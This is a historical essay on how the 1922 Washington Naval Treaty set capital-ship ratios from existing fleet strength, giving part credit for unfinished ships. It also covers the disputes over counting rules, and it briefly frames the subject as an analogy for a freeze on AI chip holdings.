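# Existing naval strength as the basis of the 1922 Washington capital-ship ratios, and what a similar freeze would mean for AI chips

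## The naval building race of 1921 and the treaty that ended it

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty came out of a conference that opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. On the first day Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed that the naval powers immediately stop building their largest warships and accept quotas based on the fleets they already had. The five governments adopted most of his plan. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) calls the treaty the first naval disarmament treaty to put a practical limit on the capital ships and aircraft carriers of great powers.

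A freeze on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, would follow the same method if each state or firm received a quota in proportion to the chips it held on a chosen day. Counting ships in 1921 required some specialized terms.

### Ships, tons and stages of construction

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, the largest and most heavily armed kinds of warship of the period. Battleships had the thickest armour. Battlecruisers carried guns of similar size and were faster, but were usually less well protected. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) defines a future capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches. The most important warships of 1921 were far above these thresholds.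 The lightest American battleships on the treaty's list displaced 20,000 tons, and the heaviest ship on it, the British battlecruiser Hood, displaced 41,200.

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The treaty measured it in long tons of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kilograms). Because a ship weighs more with full tanks and magazines, the negotiators also had to agree on how full it should be when measured. They defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a finished ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The fuel a navy needed to cross an ocean and fight there therefore did not count toward its treaty tonnage.

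A capital ship passed through four stages, and a good deal of the later argument turned on them:

- **Authorised:** the legislature has approved the ship. The navy may already be spending money on designs, steel and guns.
- **Laid down:** the shipyard has placed the keel, the long spine of the hull, on the slipway.
- **Launched:** the hull is afloat. Much of the heavy and expensive work, such as fitting the gun turrets, still lies ahead.
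- **Completed:** the ship is ready to join the fleet.

### Three building programmes

The American programme was the oldest. Congress took it up in the summer of 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and it called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa tried to cut it to two battleships and four battlecruisers but lost by 60 votes to 14, according to Voteview's *64th Congress > Senate > Vote 188* (1916). In August the House of Representatives accepted the Senate's sixteen ships by 285 votes to 51, and the New Zealand Herald, in *United States Navy* (1916), gave the building period as three years.

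Five years later the yards had completed one of the sixteen. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which prints the two opening speeches and the American proposal, puts spending on the other fifteen at more than $330 million, or about $22 million a ship. It lists some of them as between 60 and just over 80 per cent built. President Woodrow Wilson had kept the programme going after the armistice. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he held that the country had to join the League of Nations or arm itself for a harsher world, and the Senate had rejected membership.

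Japan's navy wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, as powerful as the American ships and numerous enough to deter an American offensive across the Pacific. In July 1920 the navy minister explained part of this plan to a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament. His estimates covered four new battleships, four battlecruisers, twelve cruisers and many smaller vessels, at a cost of 680 million yen. *Japanese Navy* (1920), in the Star (Christchurch), reported that he also told the committee Japanese yards could build two capital ships a year, a rate at which the eight would take four years.

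Britain had come out of the war with the strongest navy in the world, but a growing number of its ships were going out of date. It responded to the other two programmes by planning four ships that the Americans called the "new Hoods". They were to displace 172,000 tons in total, or about 43,000 each, somewhat more than the Hood. The British government had spent money on them, but Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes them as authorised and not yet under construction, which made Britain's programme the least advanced of the three.

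The proposal that Hughes put to the conference gives the stage of every ship in the three programmes, as the American delegation saw it:

| Stage in November 1921 | United States | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Launched | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| On the slipway | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Not laid down, some material assembled | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other ships not laid down | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 4 |

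Both programmes had sixteen ships, but all the American ships had at least been laid down, while ten of the Japanese ones had not. Each programme also gave the other navies a reason to build. The United States and Japan had continued with plans made during the war, and Britain then had to try to match them. Hughes told the delegates that if work continued on the ships already in the yards, rival ships would inevitably follow, and the race would go on as long as the money lasted.

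### What each government could afford

The powers in the race were all running short of money, and Japan was in the worst position. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to about 484 million in 1921, which The National Interest puts at almost a third of all national spending. Army spending added to the burden, and in March 1921 the Diet passed a budget that gave half the national revenue to armaments. The Auckland Star, in *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921), noted that the members attached a warning that public discipline was decaying as people found it harder to make a living. By one estimate the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent that year, and the government was seeking loans on Wall Street while arming against the United States. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had won the cabinet's approval for the new ships, but he now admitted that national wealth had not kept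 pace with naval spending and said he was at his wit's end.

Prime Minister David Lloyd George was attached to British supremacy at sea, and his senior admiral, David Beatty, had vowed never to surrender it to America. But in December 1920 Lloyd George told his colleagues that entering a building contest with the United States would be their biggest decision since 1914. Britain would be competing against the greatest resources in the world, and it owed the Americans a large war debt on which they could demand harsh terms. Its output then fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921. The owners of the popular newspapers were also attacking battleships as a waste, and Lloyd George half agreed, since he suspected that new technology had already made such ships obsolete.

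The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, an index of its diplomatic correspondence for 1921, includes an embassy telegram of 4 August reporting that Parliament had voted money for a larger navy. Winston Churchill had urged the House of Commons to go into the coming conference with adequate strength. The British government evidently still saw some use in ordering ships, even though it meant to negotiate over them.

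The United States had the strongest economy of the three and could afford to build, although it too was in a slump, but Congress stood in the way. Senator William Borah of Idaho, a Republican who had fought against the League, wanted to show that staying out of it did not require a bigger navy. He introduced a resolution calling on the president to invite Britain and Japan to agree to reduce naval building, and Congress adopted it by a wide margin. Others wanted to spend the money at home, as the National WWII Museum recounts in *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

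This was awkward for Warren Harding, who had become president in March 1921 after calling for "a big navy and a big merchant marine". He felt strongly about finishing the six battlecruisers. A month before the conference he told a friendly journalist, off the record, that if the other powers would not agree and wanted a race, the United States would "go to it". The country had the industrial capacity to carry out this threat. It is much less certain that Congress would have voted the money, though a refusal from London or Tokyo would have made it far easier for Harding to persuade them. Britain and Japan therefore wanted to end the race because they could not keep up, while the American government wanted a treaty because Congress might otherwise stop the programme and leave it with nothing in exchange.

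### Who was invited and who was not

On 8 July 1921 Hughes asked his diplomats to find out whether Britain, France, Italy and Japan would come to Washington to discuss armaments. On the same day the British government, facing a question in the House of Commons, proposed a conference on the Pacific and the Far East. The Americans combined the two proposals and sent formal invitations on 11 August. In its announcement, the White House (1921) based its case almost entirely on cost. It said that productive labour was "staggering under an economic burden" and that spending on rival armaments made up most of that burden.

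Nine nations attended the conference, but only five took part in the talks on armaments. China was invited only to discuss Far Eastern questions, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal were invited on the same terms in October. Hughes told the conference that Harding would have liked to invite every power but had kept to the main victors of the war because they controlled most of the world's armament and a small group could act quickly. France and Italy were no longer in the race, but 1914-1918-online attributes their inclusion to Britain's reluctance to be the only European state under a naval treaty.

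Several governments asked to take part and were refused. The State Department told Spain in July that the invitations were only for the principal Allied powers, and Belgium received much the same answer about the naval talks. Germany had no battle fleet left to limit. The Royal Navy interned the German High Seas Fleet after the armistice (Somogyi and Blanton 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*), and the German crews sank most of the ships at their moorings in June 1919. The peace treaty signed later that month tightly limited what Germany could build.

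The sharpest protest came from Soviet Russia, which the United States did not recognise. On 19 July its commissar for foreign affairs, Chicherin, wrote to the organising powers that Russia had a Pacific coast and could not accept a conference on the region held without it. He added that his government sympathised with disarmament, but that its exclusion would force it to ignore whatever the others decided. The Far Eastern Republic, a separate state in eastern Siberia, also asked to attend. Hughes replied that, since Russia had no single recognised government, the whole conference would look after legitimate Russian interests as a "moral trusteeship", a phrase the Waikato Times printed in *Later* (1921). Chicherin protested again on 2 November. The American wireless station at Constantinople picked up his note, and *The High Commissioner at Constantinople (Bristol) to the Secretary of State*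 relayed it to Washington on 9 November, three days before the conference opened. The organisers had chosen the participants in the naval talks largely by fleet size, so states with few or no ships had no say in the naval limits.

### The treaty of 6 February 1922

The five powers signed the treaty after twelve weeks of talks. They gave up their capital-ship programmes and agreed to lay down no new capital ships until 12 November 1931, apart from a few named exceptions. They also fixed the total tonnage of capital ships that each state could build after this naval holiday to replace its old ones. The United States and the British Empire received 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each on the same scale. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the totals allowed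 for fifteen ships of the largest size in the American and British fleets, nine in the Japanese, and five each in the French and Italian. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications in Washington, and was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any power could end it for all five, on or after that date, by giving two years' notice.

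## Why the Americans proposed existing strength instead of naval need

The American government could set each state's limit according to the navy it needed, given its coasts, colonies and likely enemies, or according to the ships it already had. The US Navy spent the summer of 1921 working from need. By October a small group around the assistant secretary of the navy had turned to existing strength, and Hughes based his proposal on it.

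### The General Board's plans

The State and Navy Departments made their policies on naval limitation separately. In the Navy Department, the General Board, the senior officers who advised the secretary, did most of the work. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, notes that secretaries sometimes followed the Board's advice, sometimes ignored it and sometimes didn't ask for it. Soon after Harding approached the other powers, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary and a son of the former president, asked the Board what counted as a "naval unit" and what relative strengths would be fair among the five navies. Two weeks later Hughes asked the Board for a "yardstick" for limiting the navies.

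The Board based its answer on strategy. It believed that only the American navy balanced Britain in the Atlantic and checked Japan in the Pacific. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and the Board was "reasonably certain" that Japan would join any British war against the United States. It therefore wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's or, if the alliance continued, equal to the two combined.

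The Board proposed that the three powers keep building capital ships, largely by finishing those already laid down, until the United States and Britain had 1,000,000 tons each and Japan had 600,000. The American figure was 475,000 tons above the treaty's, enough for thirteen more ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. A rule based on whether a ship had been laid down also suited the Americans, because only they had laid down their whole programme.

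### "Stop now"

Roosevelt thought this was folly. Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, quotes his recollection, years later, that the Board had based its limits on "naval needs" and had arrived at an increase in the American fleet. Roosevelt turned to William Veazie Pratt, a captain on the Board who soon became a rear admiral and whom he considered the ablest statesman in the navy. By Roosevelt's account, he and Pratt came up with existing strength as the basis for the American plan, though he may have overstated his part. Braisted writes that Hughes and the delegation adopted the "stop now" plan, which Roosevelt and Pratt helped put together as advisers.

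Roosevelt, Pratt and Admiral Coontz also sat on a committee that sent three plans to the Board and the navy secretary on 20 October. Three weeks later, Hughes proposed to Britain and Japan the same submarine limits as the plan that the Navy Department preferred, so at least part of the proposal was final by 20 October. The "stop now" plan halted capital-ship building at about half the tonnage that the Board had asked for, and Hughes went ahead despite the Board's protest.

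The shares, however, hardly changed. A million tons to 600,000 is a ratio of 5:3, and Braisted describes the "stop now" plan as designed to produce 5:5:3. American naval officers had been asking for that ratio since the war because they thought they might have to fight Britain in one ocean and Japan in the other. The change of rule halved the size of the fleets and left the United States with the relative position its admirals had already decided it needed. Hughes also called it essential to maintain the country's relative naval strength, in a remark that opens the U.S. Naval Institute's *London Treaty and American Naval Policy*.

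### Hughes's speech

Hughes began by explaining why earlier attempts to reduce the burden of armaments had failed. The Tsar called a conference at The Hague in 1899, which ended with a resolution that limits would be desirable. The second Hague conference, in 1907, produced another resolution, after Germany declared itself absolutely opposed to discussing disarmament. Hughes said the time for resolutions, statistics and investigations had passed, because governments already knew the essential facts. He also refused to wait until the conference had dealt with the Far East.

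He then argued from the race itself to the rule for ending it:

1. Competition between building programmes was the core of the problem. One programme led to another, so an agreement on how to go on competing would not work, and the powers had to stop at once.
2. Stopping meant heavy losses on unfinished ships. The powers had to accept them, because finishing those ships would keep the race going.
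3. No power would make the sacrifice alone, so they had to agree on sacrifices that were fair to each.
4. To judge what was fair, they had to look at the strength that the great naval powers already had, "including the extent of construction already effected" in ships on the way.

Hughes justified this last step by saying that "one nation is as free to compete as another". Each could find grounds for building, and could demand the chance to match whatever another did.

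He did not explain how this leads to using existing strength, but the connection is fairly clear. If the conference had allowed one state a larger fleet than it had because its position was exposed, every other state could have pointed to its own coastline or trade routes, and the delegates would have continued the competition through argument. If all of them stop where they are, nobody has to build anything to reach a quota.

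Equal freedom to compete does not obviously imply unequal quotas, since a delegate could have started from the same premise and concluded that every state should have the same limit. Hughes's conclusion also requires each government to prefer its present rank to the one it would expect after more years of building. Britain and Japan had good reason to prefer their present rank, because they were competing with a much richer country. According to 1914-1918-online, Britain's worst outcome was a continued race, in which it could only have come third. The United States had the most to gain from continuing to build, at least if Congress had been willing to pay, and that made it easier for Hughes to present the plan as an American sacrifice.

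He summed up the plan in four principles, which the Senate printed with the proposal in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921):

- The powers should abandon all their capital-ship building programmes, both actual and projected.
- They should reduce further by scrapping some of their older ships.
- They should have regard, "in general", to the existing naval strength of the powers concerned.
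- They should use capital-ship tonnage to measure the strength of navies, and allow each power smaller warships in proportion.

The words "in general" left the delegates some room to bargain. Hughes used that room himself when he postponed the question of France and Italy, arguing that the war had affected their existing strength. Nor would any navy simply keep what it had, since older ships would be scrapped. The Americans based the shares on existing strength but chose the overall level of tonnage separately.

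### Could the powers have agreed on needs?

In their report, the American delegates defended the existing-strength rule by arguing that the conference could never have settled claims of need, because a power that asked for more than its existing strength would have met similar claims from all the others. Harding sent the report to the Senate on 10 February 1922, four days after the signing, according to the U.S. State Department's list of conference papers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Armament Limitation* made much the same point in 1934, saying that the leading nations could not all fulfil their aims without coming into conflict.

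The three largest naval powers tried negotiating from need in 1927, when they met at Geneva to limit cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that patrolled trade routes. The 1922 treaty had capped the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage. Britain, with shipping routes all over the world, said it needed seventy to seventy-five cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, calculated that this would come to 600,000 tons, double the General Board's recommendation. The Americans went up to 400,000 tons, but the conference still failed. Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the American delegation could have accepted either the high British total or the low Japanese one, but that Britain and Japan were too far apart for this to help. Braisted puts more weight on a dispute between the Americans and the British over how many heavily armed cruisers to allow. On either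 account, the delegates had no agreed starting point and argued about requirements until they gave up.

The later cruiser negotiations suggest that "never" was too strong, though. In 1929 the Americans suggested counting cruisers in equivalent tons, adjusted for age and guns, so that Britain could have many small cruisers and the United States fewer large ones while the two stayed equal in fighting strength. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 per cent of a new one, while the General Board said 50 per cent. Negotiators can compromise on differences like these, and Braisted credits the formula with bringing the two governments back to negotiation and then to an agreement. Needs were therefore negotiable, at least between two powers that had already accepted equality with each other, although agreement took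 nearly three years from the Geneva meeting. Hughes wanted to stop a race while ships were on the slipways, and for that purpose his case against arguing about needs seems to me mostly right, though somewhat overstated.

### What the count favoured

Existing strength had the great advantage of being a matter of fact. Any naval attaché could count the ships in a harbour, and each admiralty knew roughly how far its rivals had got with new ones. By naming the ships and the ratio on the first day, Hughes also set the point from which everyone else had to argue, which 1914-1918-online likens to dropping an anchor. Douglas reports that when the other governments replied on 15 November, they were generally satisfied with the plan, but each delegation, France's and Japan's in particular, hinted that its own circumstances deserved special treatment. They were still claiming need, but now as grounds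 for exceptions to an American figure. Roosevelt advised sticking to the ratio "religiously", because any departure would lead to trouble with France.

Existing strength was a less solid fact than it looked, because it depended on how ships were counted. The Japanese delegation at first maintained that the true ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan was 147:100:70.5, which gave Japan well over the 60 per cent of American strength that Hughes offered. The Americans reached 5:5:3 by giving part credit for unfinished ships, of which they had more than anyone else. Braisted recounts that at Geneva the British disclosed that they had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons instead of the treaty's standard tons, and that the real total was about 604,000. That put the three fleets closer to 6:5:3.

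American officers also complained that tonnage left out too much. The General Board pointed to Britain's worldwide bases and to its merchant fleet, which had five times as many large ships suitable for conversion into cruisers. Time later quoted an American assessment that no mathematical ratio could cover every factor in naval strength, and that if Britain was a 5 and Japan a 3, the United States was about a 4.

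Giving part credit for unfinished ships favoured whoever had spent money most recently, which in 1921 was chiefly the United States. The date of the count also mattered. A count in 1919 would have favoured Britain, whose wartime fleet was still fairly new, and one in 1924 would have favoured the Americans, provided that Congress had paid for the remaining fifteen ships. Hughes chose a date in between, when the American ships were far enough along to earn substantial credit but not so far along that scrapping them was unthinkable.

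The Americans were also less attached to existing strength in other kinds of ship. Hughes proposed limits of 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan, and any power below its limit could build up to it. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, objected that this would enlarge the submarine fleets, since Britain's was the largest in the world at only 80,000 tons. When the British suggested halving the limits, a captain on Roosevelt's staff replied that the United States needed submarines to defend its Pacific islands. By the Geneva conference of 1927, the United States had laid down two cruisers of the heaviest type, while the British Empire had thirteen under construction. The United States again asked for the 5:5:3 ratio instead of limits based on existing fleets. It argued from existing strength for capital ships, which it had just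 built heavily, but from the ratio or from need in classes where it was behind.

### The effect of surprise

A rule based on present holdings gives every state a reason to increase its holdings before they are counted. Governments had known since July 1921 that a conference on armaments was coming, but they did not know how the Americans planned to measure strength or which date they would use for the count.

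Hughes involved few people in preparing the proposal. A member of the citizens' committee that advised the American delegation later complained, in remarks published by the U.S. Naval Institute, that the delegates had relied on the committee very little. The other governments heard the rule, the date and the list of ships in a single speech. After that, they had little to gain by rushing construction, because under the proposal any new work on a capital ship would be scrapped.

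How much building the surprise prevented depends on how the rule counts unfinished ships. If they get part credit, building faster helps only a little. At three years per capital ship, the three months between the formal invitations and the speech were enough to add about a twelfth of a ship to each hull on the slipway. The Americans, who had the plan by 20 October, could have added about 2 per cent of a ship to each hull between then and the speech. A rule that counts keels is much easier to exploit, since a yard with steel to hand can lay a keel long before it can build a ship.

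For smaller warships, Hughes proposed that the powers could finish every cruiser, destroyer and submarine whose keel they had laid by 11 November 1921, the day before he spoke. Nobody could therefore qualify more ships by laying them down after hearing the speech. The conference never agreed on total tonnages for these ships, so the cut-off did not come into force. The date for capital ships was harder to defend because a ship could be nearly finished on the day of the count. Japan soon disputed how the Americans had classed the battleship Mutsu.

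After 1922 no government could repeat the surprise, because each expected further conferences and knew that its existing ships would matter. When the Geneva talks broke down, the General Board and Congress moved to expand the American cruiser programme. By February 1929 the United States had thirty-three cruisers built, under construction or authorised, with a planned total of just over 300,000 tons, about the figure it had asked for at Geneva.

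## How built and unbuilt ships were counted

After 12 November 1921 every government knew the date of the count, but the delegates still had to agree on whether to include unfinished ships. American yards had fifteen unfinished capital ships and Japanese yards had five. Counting these ships as existing strength put the United States roughly level with Britain, while excluding them put Britain well ahead. The choice also changed Japan's share, which Hughes and Katō were still arguing about in December.

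### The counting rule

Hughes credited each state with the full tonnage of its finished ships, and with an unfinished ship only as far as the builders had got. Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, a press cable from Washington in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, explained that a ship 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship of its size. As a formula:

S = C + f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …

S is a state's strength in tons, and C is the combined tonnage of its completed ships. Each P is the tonnage one unfinished ship will have when complete, and the f beside it is the fraction of that ship built by the base date, from 0 (not started) to 1 (ready for sea).

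The Newport News yard launched the battleship West Virginia a week after Hughes spoke. It was to displace 32,000 tons. The navy had spent $15 million on it and expected to spend another $10 million, so it was 60 per cent complete by cost. Part credit counts that fraction, f, of its tonnage and adds 0.6 × 32,000 = 19,200 tons to American strength. The ship would add nothing under a rule that counts only completed ships (f = 0) and all 32,000 tons under a rule that treats every programme as finished (f = 1).

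Part credit therefore depends on how one measures progress. Spending is a doubtful measure because a navy orders armour and guns long before a yard can fit them. At the West Virginia's price of about $780 a ton, the fifteen unfinished American ships, with a planned tonnage of 618,000, would have cost some $480 million. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, or over two thirds, yet only two of the fifteen were afloat on the day of the count. The $780 price, which comes from a newspaper, may leave out guns and armour, in which case the true fraction was lower. Britain had spent money on its four new Hoods but laid no keels, so they would get a small credit if the experts counted money and none if they counted work on the slipway.

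### The American and Japanese figures

In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that the United States had not picked a ratio for Japan. He said the American count had put the two countries "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and he had offered 10:6 to be generous. He gave no more exact figure. The press cable of 19 November likewise put Japan nearer 50 than 60 per cent of American or British strength.

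The Japanese delegation's figures were 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, which left the two sides at least fifteen points apart on Japan's share. Each side's figure also suited it. The General Board had wanted a 5:3 ratio before the ships were counted, and 1914-1918-online notes that the Japanese navy had calculated it would need at least 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific.

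Naval officers from the three countries then met informally to compare calculations. On 5 December Hughes told the French ambassador that they had found "no important difference so far as figures were concerned", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). The officers disagreed about whether to count ships under construction, so the gap did not come from bad intelligence about each other's yards.

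The Japanese left out unfinished ships. This removed fifteen American ships but only a few Japanese ones, since Japan maintained that the Mutsu, which the Americans had classed as unfinished, was already in service. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done and left out planned ships that had not been started, which excluded the new Hoods and eight of the sixteen ships in the Japanese programme.

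### The same fleets under different rules

Readers can redo the count from the American proposal, which lists the ships each navy would keep and those it would give up. The tonnages below come from the Senate's printing of the proposal, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), and, for the ships kept, from Papers Past's *Large Firms Will Suffer*, a newspaper summary of 15 November.

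| Tons | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships to keep | 604,450 | 500,650 | 299,700 |
| Older completed ships to scrap | 411,375 | 227,740 | 159,828 |
| New ships to give up, at their full planned size | 172,000 | 618,000 | 289,100 |

Britain's second figure is a little too high because it had already disposed of some of its older ships. The last Japanese figure covers seven ships: the Mutsu, four on the slipways, and two for which the yards had only gathered material. The proposal gives no tonnage for the other eight.

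The next table shows each navy's strength, with the United States set at 100. The part-credit row assumes that every unfinished American and Japanese ship was half built, since the real fractions varied from ship to ship. It gives Britain no credit for the new Hoods.

| How unfinished ships count | Britain, with older ships | Japan, with older ships | Britain, without older ships | Japan, without older ships |
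|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (completed ships only) | 139 | 63 | 121 | 60 |
| At half their size (part credit) | 98 | 58 | 75 | 55 |
| At full size (ships finished) | 88 | 56 | 69 | 53 |

Hughes's claim that the ratio was nearer 10:5 than 10:6 is true only if Japan is below 55 on a scale where the United States is 100. With part credit for unfinished ships and the older ships left out, Japan comes to 54.9, so the claim barely holds. With the older ships included, Japan comes to 58 and the claim fails. The claim holds more comfortably if the Americans measured their own progress by spending, because counting the American ships at 68 per cent and the Japanese at half lowers Japan to 48. The claim was defensible, but only on choices that favoured the United States.

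No cell in the table reaches the Japanese figure of 70.5. The closest is the count of completed ships including older ones, which puts Britain at 139 and Japan at 63. Japan rises to 68 if the Mutsu counts as complete, at its later treaty tonnage of 33,800. The Japanese experts therefore probably counted every finished ship, old and new. A different list of old ships, or a different way of measuring tons, could explain the remaining two or three points.

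The choice of rule mattered much more to Britain than to Japan. British strength ranges from 69 to 139 per cent of American strength, while Japan's stays between 53 and 63 per cent. Britain's completed fleet was between a fifth and two fifths larger than the American one, so the American claim to parity rested on the ships still being built. Britain accepted that claim without much argument. Japan argued over every point because its navy had fixed on 70 per cent, although leaving out unfinished ships would not have brought it to that figure without the Mutsu.

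Japan would have done best under a rule that counted ships not yet begun. If the eight ships it had not begun were about the same size as the other seven, some 41,300 tons each, they would have added about 330,000 tons. Japan would then have had 80 per cent of American strength with older ships included, and 82 per cent without them. But at two capital ships a year, the rate the Japanese navy minister had given to the Diet, the yards would not have finished the programme until about 1928.

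Forecasts of the race depended heavily on the year chosen. In March 1921 a British minister told Parliament how many capital ships embodying the lessons of the war each navy would have if building continued. The figures were 18 American, 8 Japanese and 1 British for 1924, and 18, 11 and 1 for 1925 (Hansard, 1921). Japan would have 44 per cent of the American number in 1924 and 61 per cent in 1925. The Admiralty later counted all the capital ships "of fighting value" that each navy would have if the treaty failed. It gave the United States 41 and Britain and Japan 23 each, which put Japan at 56 per cent of the American total (Hansard, 1922). By then it expected Japan to add only four ships beyond those already building.

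Hughes had good reason to refuse credit for ships that had only been authorised. A legislature can authorise a battleship quickly, so crediting such ships would have rewarded whichever government had announced the most ships.

### Whether an unfinished ship is strength

The Japanese position fit the ordinary meaning of "existing strength," since a hull without turrets cannot fight. Counting the unfinished American ships also gave the United States credit for strength it might never have had, because Congress might not have paid to finish them.

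Hughes replied that his government could not ignore construction it had already carried out, which was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". His argument was strongest for two battleships, the Colorado and the Washington. An official statement of 15 December, printed in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, described them as about 90 per cent complete. On the American programme's three-year schedule, the remaining tenth would take less than four months. It would be strange to leave such a ship out of the count in November and then include its full 32,000 tons in March.

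When only completed ships count, a state's relative tonnage can rise or fall by several percentage points because a yard hands over a ship a month early. Early in 1921 an official statement to the House Naval Affairs Committee, reproduced by Papers Past, gave the United States 16 battleships of 435,750 tons and Japan 10 capital ships of 283,320 tons, or 65 per cent of the American tonnage. By November two more American battleships had joined the fleet while Japan still had ten capital ships, and Japan's tonnage had fallen to 60 per cent of the American total. If unfinished ships get part credit, the ratio changes gradually, since a month's work on a hull adds about a month's worth of tonnage.

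Part credit values two half-built ships as highly as one finished ship. This makes more sense for a government deciding whether to continue a race than for an admiral who has to fight next week, because the money already spent on a hull reduces what the government must still spend to finish the ship. Hughes was trying to stop a race, so he had the better argument, at least for ships as far along as the Colorado. His argument was weaker for ships with little more than a keel, because nearly all their cost still lay ahead and Congress could most easily have cancelled them.

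American accounts of the plan did not always follow the American rule for counting ships. In a December statement preserved on Papers Past, the delegation pressed France to accept a similar cut and described the proposal as a 40 per cent reduction in the naval strength of the three powers. On completed ships alone, the cut was 40 per cent for Britain, 35 for Japan and 31 for the United States. The American cut reaches 40 per cent only if some of the unfinished tonnage counts as strength the country gave up.

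During the Senate's debate on the treaty in March 1922, Senator Williams of Mississippi read out a magazine article calculating that the plan would leave the United States with only 4,000 fewer tons of capital ships than it then had (Congressional Record, 1922). The article did not count ships still under construction, and neither had the Japanese.

A cable of 1 December in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* reported that the ratio had passed from the naval experts to Hughes, Katō and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, as a question of principle. According to a dispatch held by the U.S. State Department, Japan's foreign minister, Uchida, also said in Tokyo that the government had taken the ratio away from the naval experts and given it to the delegation to settle as part of a larger question. Within two weeks Hughes, Katō and Balfour settled on the American ratio without having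 to decide whose arithmetic was right, in a bargain that let Japan keep the Mutsu.

### The fleets that the proposal left

Hughes presented the ratio as 10:10:6, but the fleets on his list did not stand at that ratio. The Spectator (1921) set the ships that each navy would keep beside the maximum tonnage that it could later have:

| | Ships kept | Tons kept | Ratio of tons kept | Maximum after replacement, in tons | Ratio of maximums |
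|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 5 | 500,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 22 | 604,450 | 6 | 500,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 299,700 | 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

Britain would keep four more ships and about 104,000 more tons than the United States, and would lose that lead only as new ships replaced old ones. The tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets stood at 5:6:3. Japan's tonnage was already almost exactly 60 per cent of the American total, without any credit for unfinished ships.

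The Americans got this result by choosing which old ships to scrap. The United States would scrap its battleships older than the Delaware and North Dakota, Britain those older than the King George V class, and Japan those older than the Settsu. Each navy had its own cut-off, so the drafters could move a ship or two across it until the totals were close to the shares they wanted. If Japan had also kept one of its older battleships, its share would have risen by several points.

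The revised lists in December narrowed the British lead but did not remove it. Papers Past's *Capital Ships* put the British fleet at about 580,000 tons and the American at 525,850, so Britain kept about a tenth more than the United States. Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* later reported the Japanese fleet at 301,320 tons, or 57 per cent of the American figure. When it signed the treaty, Japan had therefore agreed to keep slightly less than three fifths of the American tonnage.

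The December newspaper report explained that the delegates regarded the British and American totals as equal in value because the British ships were less modern. Nobody published a formula. On the November lists, the two fleets are equal if a British ton counts as about 0.83 of an American ton. Hughes's principle was that tonnage would measure strength, but the delegates had quietly adjusted the tonnage of the British navy, the largest in the world, for age.

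### Tonnage as the measure

Hughes told the conference that the American naval experts thought capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of the relative strength of navies. They reasoned that a navy's smaller warships should be in reasonable proportion to its battle fleet, so one number could represent the whole navy. Tonnage can also be added up across ships of different designs, and rivals can estimate it from a hull's dimensions. Hughes told Tokyo that he did not think anyone was contesting the measure, but Katō had already done so at the conference's second meeting. The Spectator reported that Katō accepted the plan in principle but wanted some changes to tonnage as the measure of naval strength.

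The navies had not yet agreed on how to measure a ship's tonnage. The American proposal required only that the same rules for determining tonnage apply to every navy, and the delegates defined standard displacement later. The official statement of early 1921 had put Japan's ten capital ships at 283,320 tons, while Hughes's list put what were evidently the same ten at 299,700. The difference was nearly 6 per cent, larger than the gap between some of the rival ratios.

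Of the factors left out of the count, age caused the most trouble during the conference. British ships were older, and British experts calculated that after ten years without building, twelve of them would be due for replacement, compared with four American ships and one Japanese ship. Once building resumed, Britain would for a time have had far more new ships than the other two navies. The British pointed this out to the Americans, who agreed, and by 1 December the experts were looking for a way to keep the principle of a naval holiday without this effect.

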